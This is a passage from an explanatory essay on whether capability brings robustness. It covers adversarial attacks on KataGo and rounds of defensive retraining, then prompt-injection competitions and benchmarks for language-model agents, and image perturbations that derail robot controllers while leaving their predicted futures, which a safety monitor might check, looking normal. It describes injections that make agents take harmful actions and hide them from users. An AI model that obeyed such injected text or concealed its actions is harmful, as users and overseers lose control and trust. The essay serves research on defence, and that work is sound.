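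But KataGo's training never computes a best response. Each copy improves its moves by searching with the value head that both copies share. To find the cyclic attack, a copy playing White at move 74 would have to spend more than a hundred moves attacking stones that the value head rates as safe, in a game it rates as lost. The search would nearly always choose other moves. The ring then never dies, and the network never gets the example that would correct it. Victim-play avoids this problem because the adversary has its own value head, which learned from the results that such attacks succeed.

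Wang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the passing error, namely that the adversary's games look very different from anything in self-play.

Wu had noticed the misjudgement of rings in 2020 or 2021, at least a year before the attack. He tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, as he recalls, MiniGo, three other programs built like AlphaZero, and found the same error in all of them. But nobody knew that an opponent could produce these rare positions in almost every game.

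### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, even though its search was still predicting KataGo's replies. Both programs were playing at a superhuman level. The adversary loses to weak amateurs, but as one of the paper's authors points out in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would belong in the top 250.

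The adversary beats other programs less often than one might expect if they share KataGo's error. An experienced Go player, commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, attributes this to the adversary's reliance on KataGo's habits. The adversary is losing for a long stretch of the game, when many replies would spoil its plan by accident, and it has learned which of these KataGo won't choose. Even after reaching a winning position, it often makes mistakes that KataGo happens not to punish. Another program can misjudge the ring just as badly and still save it because it prefers different moves.

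Humans transfer the attack to other programs more easily. Pelrine learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He sets up a small group for the program to surround, then surrounds the resulting ring and makes its capture certain before the program reacts. Meanwhile, he secures enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. According to the project site's *Human games* page, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on the Go server KGS. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program still had enough points to win.

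He also beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would win practically every game against any opponent. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. A poster in RobertJasiek's thread mentions a report that the attack worked for a player ranked 5 kyu, an ordinary club level.

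The weakness therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find. An attacker also doesn't need a copy of the program they want to beat. Pelrine beat JBXKata005 without access to its network, using what he had learned from games against the public version of KataGo.

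## Do deeper search, retraining or a new architecture remove the weakness?

A human novice who knows about the cyclic attack can defeat it by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself dies. A program far stronger than any human should be able to learn to do the same. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the original attack, tried to get Go programs to learn this. They chose Go because it seemed an easy place to succeed. The programs are already superhuman, an opponent can only make legal moves, and better defence against attacks shouldn't conflict with playing well.

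### More search

The simplest remedy is to let KataGo examine more positions before each move. This reduces the cyclic adversary's win rate, but slowly.

| KataGo's visits per move | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Search can help because KataGo simulates the rules exactly. If a simulated line continues until the ring is captured, the value head evaluates a position without those stones and correctly rates it as losing for KataGo. A short search was enough to stop the passing trick because the loss was only one move away. But the last chance to save a ring comes about six moves before the capture, so the search has to follow the right line that far.

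But the network's faulty estimates also guide the search, so the search spends few visits on the moves that surround the ring or save it. Suppose each move in a six-move line gets one in twenty of the visits that reach the position before it. Only one visit in 64 million then follows the whole line. With 4,096 visits the search gets less than three moves down this line, and with 10 million, about 2,400 times as many, it gets a little over five. Real searches redirect visits as results come in, so the true figures differ, but each further move still multiplies the number of visits needed.

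Tseng and colleagues also compared these gains with those that extra search normally brings. They fixed the number of visits for one copy of a program and measured how quickly a second copy improved against it when given more visits. Their defended programs needed more extra search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome a copy of themselves.

### Retraining on attack positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. They later added ring positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. In these games the ring is already in danger, so one copy of KataGo can win by attacking it, and the network gets examples that ordinary self-play almost never produced. Tseng and colleagues call this *positional adversarial training*.

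The retrained networks defended well against the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against a retrained network from May 2023, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues continued training it against the strongest network of December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of the special training. The resulting adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

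This adversary nearly always builds the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining stopped many other versions of the attack but left a narrower one that still worked.

### The gift attack

To look for weaknesses unrelated to rings, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the December 2023 network. They started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to exploit rings. The new adversary won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, where 64 are already enough for the network to be superhuman. Its total training took 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

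The attack depends on the *superko* rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo has a stone inside the adversary's territory and needlessly adds a second stone beside it. The adversary captures both by placing one stone. KataGo cannot capture that stone in return, because doing so would restore the board to how it looked before KataGo added its second stone. The adversary uses the extra turn to complete a second eye, which brings a large dead group back to life.

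*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, follows one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones as a gift on move 206, which did no harm yet, and it kept making similar offers. Once the adversary formed an eye at the top of the board on move 263, another gift there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that gift on move 344. It still seemed to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side on move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

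KataGo had trained with superko, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves superko forbids. The gift would have gained nothing even without the rule. KataGo's developer later found that older networks also misevaluate these positions, so the retraining on rings probably didn't create the weakness.

Pelrine reproduced the gift attack by hand against KataGo running at one visit per move, which is essentially no search. At 256 and 512 visits, he could set up the positions, but the attack failed because KataGo didn't offer the stones. His team hypothesizes that the rest of the board has to be balanced precisely, because KataGo won't offer the gift if it finds a much better move elsewhere, and it will find the danger if it searches the area too closely.

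In February 2024 the developer added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games, and the ring adversary's at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary further, against the May 2024 network. It learned to build larger, oblong rings, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 used to train the network it beat. The adversary was still improving when they stopped.

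### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had patched attacks as other people found them. Tseng and colleagues also tried *iterated adversarial training*, which alternates between attack and defence, hoping to reach a point where no new attack worked. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. About 18% of the training games were against that adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve KataGo's general skill. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it.

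After each round of training, KataGo won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had just trained on. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because their games were still in its training data. But it seldom won every game, even against opponents that play Go very badly.

After the ninth defence, Tseng and colleagues trained one more adversary. It won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512 visits. Its training took 26% as much compute as the final victim's, with both totals including all earlier training, such as that of the original KataGo and the earlier adversaries. The last round of adversary training alone took 1,005 GPU-days, about 3.6% of the victim's total.

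All of these adversaries attacked rings, but one put a very large group inside the ring, some used small groups with repeated captures, and the last used a compact diamond. A person who knows how to beat one version can almost certainly beat the others. KataGo trained on thousands of games against one version and still lost to the next. It had apparently learned to recognise particular arrangements of stones without learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

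Nine defences took 282 GPU-days in total, and nine attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Stopping any one known attack took only 8 to 85 GPU-days. But the defender can train only against attacks that exist, so the compute needed to find attacks also limited the defence, and the ratio alone doesn't show that the defender has the advantage. In several middle rounds, the adversary never became strong against a KataGo that used a lot of search, so the next defence had only a weak opponent to learn from.

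The training also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against the final defended one, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

### Attacks that fail against deeper search

An adversary that has taken part in every round might find attacks that a new one wouldn't, so Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against the final network that had no access to the intermediate versions. It started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary and found a different kind of ring.

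They named it the *atari* adversary, after the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while KataGo builds a long ring around them. Parts of this ring are *bamboo joints*, two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play at the other.

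The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo connects, as is usual, but this fills the ring's last spare liberty. The adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have escaped by capturing one of the adversary's many stones in atari.

This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, using about 5% as much compute as the victim. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and by then further training had stopped helping. Another adversary, which usually passes on its first few moves, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

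These results show progress, since the original adversary's attack on the undefended network had carried over to deep searches. But they don't show that the defended network is safe at 4,096 visits, because the adversary from the ninth round wins more than half of its games at that depth. A stalled training run is also weak evidence of safety, because the original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that beat KataGo at high visits.

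### A different architecture

If the weakness comes from convolution, a different network might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo with a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into two-by-two-point patches and can relate any patch to any other. They trained the new network from scratch on its own games, so it couldn't have learned the error by imitating a convolutional program.

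*Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, rates the resulting player as comparable to the best professionals at 32,768 visits per move. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger. Earlier Go programs had also misplayed this opening, and KataGo's developers had fixed the problem with hand-made training positions that the new network never saw.

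Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer had been trained for 563 GPU-days. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits by capturing a ring.

So the weakness doesn't require convolution, though convolution may make it worse, as Ju and colleagues' comparison of networks suggests. A layer that can relate distant points can still learn a local shortcut if the shortcut works in nearly every training game. The tested network had 16 layers and a small fraction of KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

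They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games instead of self-play and was still vulnerable to most of the attacks. Human games, like self-play games, seldom contain large rings in danger, so the shortage of examples may matter more than who plays the games.

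### Go programs in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. KataGo's training site announced a "very strong large model" in April 2026, and the project released its own transformer networks around the end of July. AI Sensei, an online service that analyses Go games, switched to the strongest of these and reported better analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

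That announcement doesn't mention testing the new networks against cyclic attacks, and no such test seems to have been reported. The new networks are probably much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built, so we can't assume its 78% loss rate applies to them. Better reading of ordinary fights also doesn't imply that they judge rings correctly, since earlier networks read such fights better than any human and still lost their rings.

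In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He started each game with two extra stones. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that this handicap and a more generous time limit were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances.

Shin had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds per move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game. The report values the two stones at about 17 points. After losing the first game heavily, Shin set out to protect this lead. He chose the flying dagger, the opening that had troubled the experimental transformer, because it settles a large area early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points after 299 moves.

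Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), a report in a South Korean daily, credits his strategy of avoiding fights and building territory. These accounts describe ordinary, careful Go and mention no cyclic attack. Pelrine had defeated KataGo years earlier by capturing rings of stones, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to do so.

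The match therefore provides evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength under a tight time limit, but almost none about its worst-case performance. The best human player needed a two-stone handicap to win two games out of three. Pelrine had beaten another top program by exploiting the ring weakness, even after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

### Training against a population

Most versions of self-play train a program against current or recent versions of itself. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) instead keeps a population of policies. It computes the best mixture of its current policies, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds it to the population and repeats.

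Rock-paper-scissors shows why this can help. Suppose the population begins with a player who always plays rock. The best response is paper. With rock and paper available, the best mixture is paper every time, so the next response is scissors. The population now contains all three moves, and its best mixture plays each a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit. A learner that only tried to beat its latest version would cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever.

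In Go, a new policy trained against a frozen population could discover the ring attack, as victim-play did. The population would then contain an attacker, and later policies would have to defend against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest this approach but didn't test it. It could require a great deal of compute, because PSRO's guarantee assumes that each new policy really is a best response, and finding a single good attack on KataGo took hundreds or thousands of GPU-days. If training misses an attack, later policies won't be trained to defend against it.

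*League training*, which DeepMind used for the video game StarCraft II, partly addresses this problem by training some members of the population only to find weaknesses in the main players. Like the Go adversaries, these exploiters don't need to be good all-round players. But the main players can't train against a weakness until an exploiter finds it.

DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, is trained with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which stops the learning from cycling. Once play settles down, the new policy becomes the reference and training starts again. In theory, repeating this leads towards a Nash equilibrium. Stratego's game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, so the method can run on very large games. But this doesn't establish how close the trained network gets to the equilibrium, and testing that would take a strong exploiter.

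In the fighting game studied in *Reinforcement Learning*, new exploiters still beat the agents trained with a population, although most of these agents were harder to exploit. No comparable result shows that population training would remove the weakness in Go.

### Does the attacker still have the advantage?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, since every defence they tested lost to a newly trained adversary. The ring attacks can also support the more hopeful view that each defence makes KataGo somewhat harder to beat.

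| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with deeper search | GPU-days of training added for this adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 2,223, from scratch |
| May 2023 | 47% | — | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 293 |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits | 1,005 |

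The main reason for optimism is how the defended networks performed with deeper search. The undefended network lost 72% of its games with 10 million visits, while the defended ones lost between 27% and 56% with less than a hundredth as much search. Attacks also became harder for a human to carry out. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with its adversary's ring attack, and he succeeded only after disguising his final threat as an ordinary, profitable capture.

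The May 2024 network had received more defensive training than the December 2023 one, yet it lost more often, and to an adversary that needed only about a quarter as much additional training. Pelrine also found the newer attack easier, and used it to beat the December network at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts.

Some of these differences are due to how well each adversary's training went. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the one trained against the December network won 27%. The December network was therefore weaker than its own adversary's win rate suggested. Any defended network may also be weaker than it appears, because a low win rate can result from either a good defence or a poor attack. The compute spent on a successful attack is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, since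 a better training method could require less.

How much a defence reduces playing strength also depends on how much robustness its developers want. KataGo's main training run spends well under 1% of its games on attack positions, and its networks have kept getting stronger. The nine-round defence devoted 18% of its games to adversaries and produced a weaker player. Neither achieved what Tseng and colleagues call *human robustness*. A program lacks it if a person of ordinary skill, told when to take over but given no hindsight, would reliably do much better. An amateur could take over from any of these networks and avoid the loss by capturing the stones inside the ring or declining to give away two stones.

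All of these attacks were trained against a frozen copy of the program, but a developer can keep updating the real one. KataGo's developer did so in February 2024, and by May both known attacks had almost stopped working. By 4 July, Pelrine was using the next attack in his own games.

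## Does greater capability bring robustness outside board games?

Go programs use a fixed network for one narrow task, so their weaknesses may not predict those of language models and robots. A language model's training covers a much wider range of tasks, and the model can reason in words about whether a message looks suspicious. Its developer also replaces it every few months. How much these advantages help against an attacker depends on which kind of capability has increased.

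### Four ways of being more capable

An agent can be more capable because its world model is more accurate, it computes more before each decision, its training covered more kinds of situations, or it can notice a failure and change what it does. Each of these advantages removes different errors.

Greater accuracy improves the worst case only if it reduces the worst errors. Halving the share of items the buying agent misjudged did not reduce them. Reducing the largest error anywhere in the model would improve the worst case and lengthen the safe horizon, but training mostly rewards average accuracy.

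More computation can correct a mistake when the agent already has the information needed to detect it. For example, a short search stopped KataGo from passing too early. But the buying agent gets the same wrong estimate for an item with F no matter how long it deliberates.

Broader training removes a blind spot if the new data cover it. A few hundred past sales of items with F would correct the buying agent's estimate, while a million sales of other items would not. Adversarial training uses attacks to find the missing examples.

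Adaptation is different because nobody has to foresee the error. A buying agent that stops buying items with F after 20 bad purchases loses 200 to the informed seller instead of 10,000. A frozen Go program can't adapt, which is why KataGo without search could lose a thousand games in a row to the same trick. A person who loses once to the ring attack can watch for rings in the next game. But an agent can adapt only if it finds out that it lost and survives the first loss. An attacker can also manipulate what the agent learns. A seller could offer valuable items with F until the agent learns to buy them, then switch to worthless ones.

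New language models usually improve in several of these ways at once, so comparing one release with the next can't show which improvement mattered. Experiments that vary one thing at a time are more informative.

### Larger models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic early study of how model size affects robustness. It tested attacks on two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. An attack counted as a success only if the model had classified the original text correctly, so a small model didn't look vulnerable just because it was inaccurate.

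Larger classifiers were more robust on some tasks but not on others. When Pythia models sorted film reviews into positive and negative, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. When Qwen models were tested on whether they would refuse harmful requests, the larger ones were consistently more robust. Those models had gone through safety training, which the classifiers had not.

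Adversarial training improved robustness more reliably than increasing model size did. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. They were also more robust when the attacking text appeared in a slightly different place than in training, but no model was reliably robust when the place was very different.

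Howe and colleagues then found that, at every model size, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computing power. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defence might eventually take less computing power than attack. That is an extrapolation from fairly small classifiers, and it assumes that the defender continues adversarial training.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for three models that score text quality. The models have 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and apparently had no adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and one type of attack worked better the larger the model was.

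### More time to think

Giving the same model longer to reason isolates the effect of computation per decision. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more robust to attack. In some tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite planted text meant to make it give a particular wrong answer. In others, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hostile instructions. In many of these tests, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although OpenAI hadn't trained it against these attacks.

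The improvement was clearest when the rule was unambiguous. Requests for harmful information were harder to defend against, because an attacker could often find a wording for which answering wasn't clearly a violation, and more thinking didn't solve that problem. In a few settings, a little extra reasoning made the attack work better at first, probably because the model needs some computation to carry out what the attacker wants. Zaremba and colleagues also devised an attack meant to make the model think less.

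They note that longer reasoning can help a model apply rules to an unfamiliar case only if the model can already separate instructions from data and knows the relevant rules. Similarly, search in Go needs a value head that evaluates a lost position as lost when the search reaches it.

Later work supports this. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helped most in models that were already fairly robust, and model size didn't explain the results. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that extra reasoning also made smaller, openly available models more robust, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the intermediate reasoning was exposed, models became consistently less robust the longer they reasoned. A plausible reason is that a longer chain of reasoning has more chances to include something unsafe.

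### Agents that read hostile text

Many language models now work as agents that read web pages, emails and files on a user's behalf. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them. An agent that follows them has mistaken the attacker's text for a legitimate instruction, much as the buying agent mistakes a maker's stamp for a sign of value.

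Gray Swan, a security company, held a large public competition to test this with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attempt usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation that led up to the injection, which real attackers usually can't.

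Developers have since reported results on a benchmark built from such competitions. The figures below are from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* and by The Decoder.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
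| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved on Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Sol, on 1,810 attacks from the first months of the year. Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison, so the two companies evidently measure slightly different things, and Astra's 8.5% can't be added to the table.

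General capability may not be the main reason for these large improvements. GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes Astra's gain largely to adversarial training, in which an automated attacker keeps producing new injections for the model to resist.

How the models rank in robustness also depends on the test. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models and the hardest to attack on Gray Swan's benchmark. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the reverse order in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, where attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

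Newer models sometimes do worse than the ones they replace. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's measure of robustness, where 1 is perfect, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding tests. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model seemed somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate, such as presenting it as an academic exercise.

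*INFUSE* (October 2026), an independent benchmark, found more failures than the developers' best figures might suggest. Averaged across model families, 19.6% of attacks on undefended agents succeeded. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 3.2% because a spending limit cut its runs short. An agent that stops before it reaches the attack can look robust, which is a reason to measure ordinary competence as well as resistance to attack.

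### Robots that imagine the future

A *world-action model* is a robot controller that learns to predict future camera images along with its actions. In principle, a safety monitor should be able to check the predicted images before the robot moves and stop it if they show something dangerous.

*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* tested several of these models under ordinary changes to what the robot sees and to its instructions, and found them highly robust. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested the worst case instead. Its attacker slightly changes each camera image before it reaches the controller, but leaves the instructions, the robot and the model's weights unchanged. The paper tested three controllers on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated manipulation tasks, with 20 trials per task.

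| Controller | Success without attack | With random noise | With attack | With attack using the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts actions only when in use | 96.5% | — | 43.1% | — |
| Predicts future and actions together | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Predicts future first, then actions | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 52.8% |

Li and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the failures come from targeted attacks, not from general fragility to altered images. Random noise of the same strength accounts for about three quarters of the drop in the second and third rows. The attack adds roughly another ten percentage points, and access to the weights adds twelve or thirteen more. So these controllers are fragile to an unfamiliar kind of disturbance even when it isn't targeted.

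Stronger disturbances do much more damage. In the table's results, the attack could change each pixel by about 8 of its 255 brightness levels. In a version of the attack that also tries to leave the predicted future unchanged, task success stayed near 97% with a limit of about one level but fell to zero with a limit of about 25. The main attack did less damage on RoboTwin, a second set of 50 tasks, where it lowered success by 7 to 18 points. Predicting the future did not consistently protect the controllers. The controller without explicit predictions lost the most on LIBERO, but the one that predicts the future first lost the most on RoboTwin.

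More worryingly, a safety check that examines only the predicted future would struggle to tell which attacked runs were about to fail. When the attack also tried to preserve the predicted future, it was nearly as damaging, leaving the two controllers that show their predictions with success rates of 63.0% and 67.0% on LIBERO. The predictions still shifted, only about 7% less than under the ordinary attack, but they shifted by similar amounts in failed and successful runs. The actions shifted more in the failed runs.

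All of this happened in simulation, and the attacker needed control of the camera feed. Finding each disturbance took seconds to tens of seconds, too slow for most real robots. Li and colleagues don't claim that the same patterns would work if painted on an object.

### Why robustness might come with capability

One argument is that a more capable system makes fewer errors for an attacker to exploit. This held within the Claude 4.5 family in Gray Swan's competition, where attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, the smallest model, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. Dziemian and colleagues also compared attack success with scores on a difficult science test across all 13 models. The correlation was −0.31, in the direction the argument predicts, but it could easily be chance. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 in size to be statistically significant,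 so the result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, although the two had similar science scores. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than raw capability.

A capable agent can also check its own work. The experiments with longer reasoning are the best evidence for this, since they held the model fixed. In the competition data, a set of proven attacks succeeded 30% of the time against a version of Kimi K2 that reasons before answering, compared with 35% against one that doesn't. But a check helps only if it can detect the error. An attacker could cause the robots to fail without making their predicted futures stand out, even though those predictions look like an independent check on the robots' actions.

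The third argument is that a capable agent will adapt after being tricked. Developers do adapt, by training the next model on attacks that beat the last one. But these tests barely measure whether a deployed agent can adapt by itself, because each attempt in the competition started the agent afresh. A person who received 15 fraudulent emails from the same source would probably become suspicious, but the agent in the test couldn't remember the earlier ones. An agent with a memory of past attacks might do better than its benchmark score suggests, as long as the attacker can't tamper with that memory.

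### Why it might not

Attackers improve too. Participants in the competition learned as they went, and the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Attackers therefore weren't running out of attacks that worked, but they may not have kept finding new weaknesses, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates and counted variations on one idea separately.

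People also had to find stronger attacks to beat the stronger models. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. This differs from Go, where the adversary that beat KataGo lost to amateurs and seldom beat other programs. Resistance to prompt injection looks more like a general skill that some models are better at. That favours the optimists, because training against one attack is then more likely to help against the next. OpenAI's results for Astra also support them. Astra was better than earlier models at resisting attempts to make it give harmful help, even when the attempts came from automated attackers quite unlike those used in its training.

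A second objection is that an attacker needs only one error that can be found. A low average success rate can conceal such errors. Only 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but attackers broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Hardly anyone expects developers to remove every such error, which would answer the objection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Schneier considers it impossible to prevent in the general case, but agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

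New abilities also expose a model to new kinds of input. In tests described by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered that to 57.1%. The same model was tested in both settings, so learning to use a screen had exposed it to attacks that its coding skill didn't help it resist. But developers can later protect a new kind of input. By July, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

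The language-model results favour a qualified version of the optimistic argument. More capable models are easier to train to be robust, and more reasoning helps a model apply what it learned in training. But neither capability nor reasoning has reliably produced robustness without training aimed at attacks.

### What a falling success rate measures

Weaknesses can remain even after a large fall in the attack success rate. Suppose an agent obeys any message that contains one odd phrase, and a typical attacker finds the phrase once in 100,000 tries. In a test that allows 15 attempts, the attacker would succeed about 0.015% of the time. But once someone finds the phrase and shares it, the attack works every time. The test measures how hard the weakness is to find by a particular method. The damage also depends on how often people can reuse it.

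The number of attempts an attacker gets can greatly affect the success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The lower actual rates suggest that the model is much easier to attack in some scenarios than in others. The results don't show whether the model would still resist in the remaining 37% of cases against a thousand attempts or a cleverer attacker.

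Success rates for old attacks also aren't directly comparable with those for an attacker who adapts to the model. Astra's 8.5% is an estimate from attacks that people had collected by April, months before its release, and nobody had designed them by studying Astra. By contrast, the 31.5% success rate that VentureBeat reports for browser tests before safeguards came from an attacker that changed its approach in response to what the model did. In Go, defended versions of KataGo did well against known adversaries but then lost to one trained specifically against them.

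Small failure rates also add up. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections. At that rate, an agent that reads 1,000 hostile messages would follow about two of them on average, and if the failures are independent, it has an 88% chance of following at least one. That may be acceptable for a shopping assistant with a spending limit, but it probably isn't for an agent that can empty a bank account.

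Even if every attempted attack on an agent fails, that gives only a statistical bound on how often attacks succeed. The programmer Willison (2026) discusses a case in which all 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed. If those attempts were independent samples of one kind of attack, we could be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 0.05% of the time. That bound wouldn't apply to a more sophisticated attacker, who would use different attacks. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

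## How can an agent guard against errors it cannot locate?

Training on known attacks protects an agent only against those attacks. The agent still has to act on a model that is wrong somewhere, without knowing where. It can try to correct the model by learning from experience, but learning can fail when the truth isn't among the possibilities the agent considers.

### When every hypothesis is false

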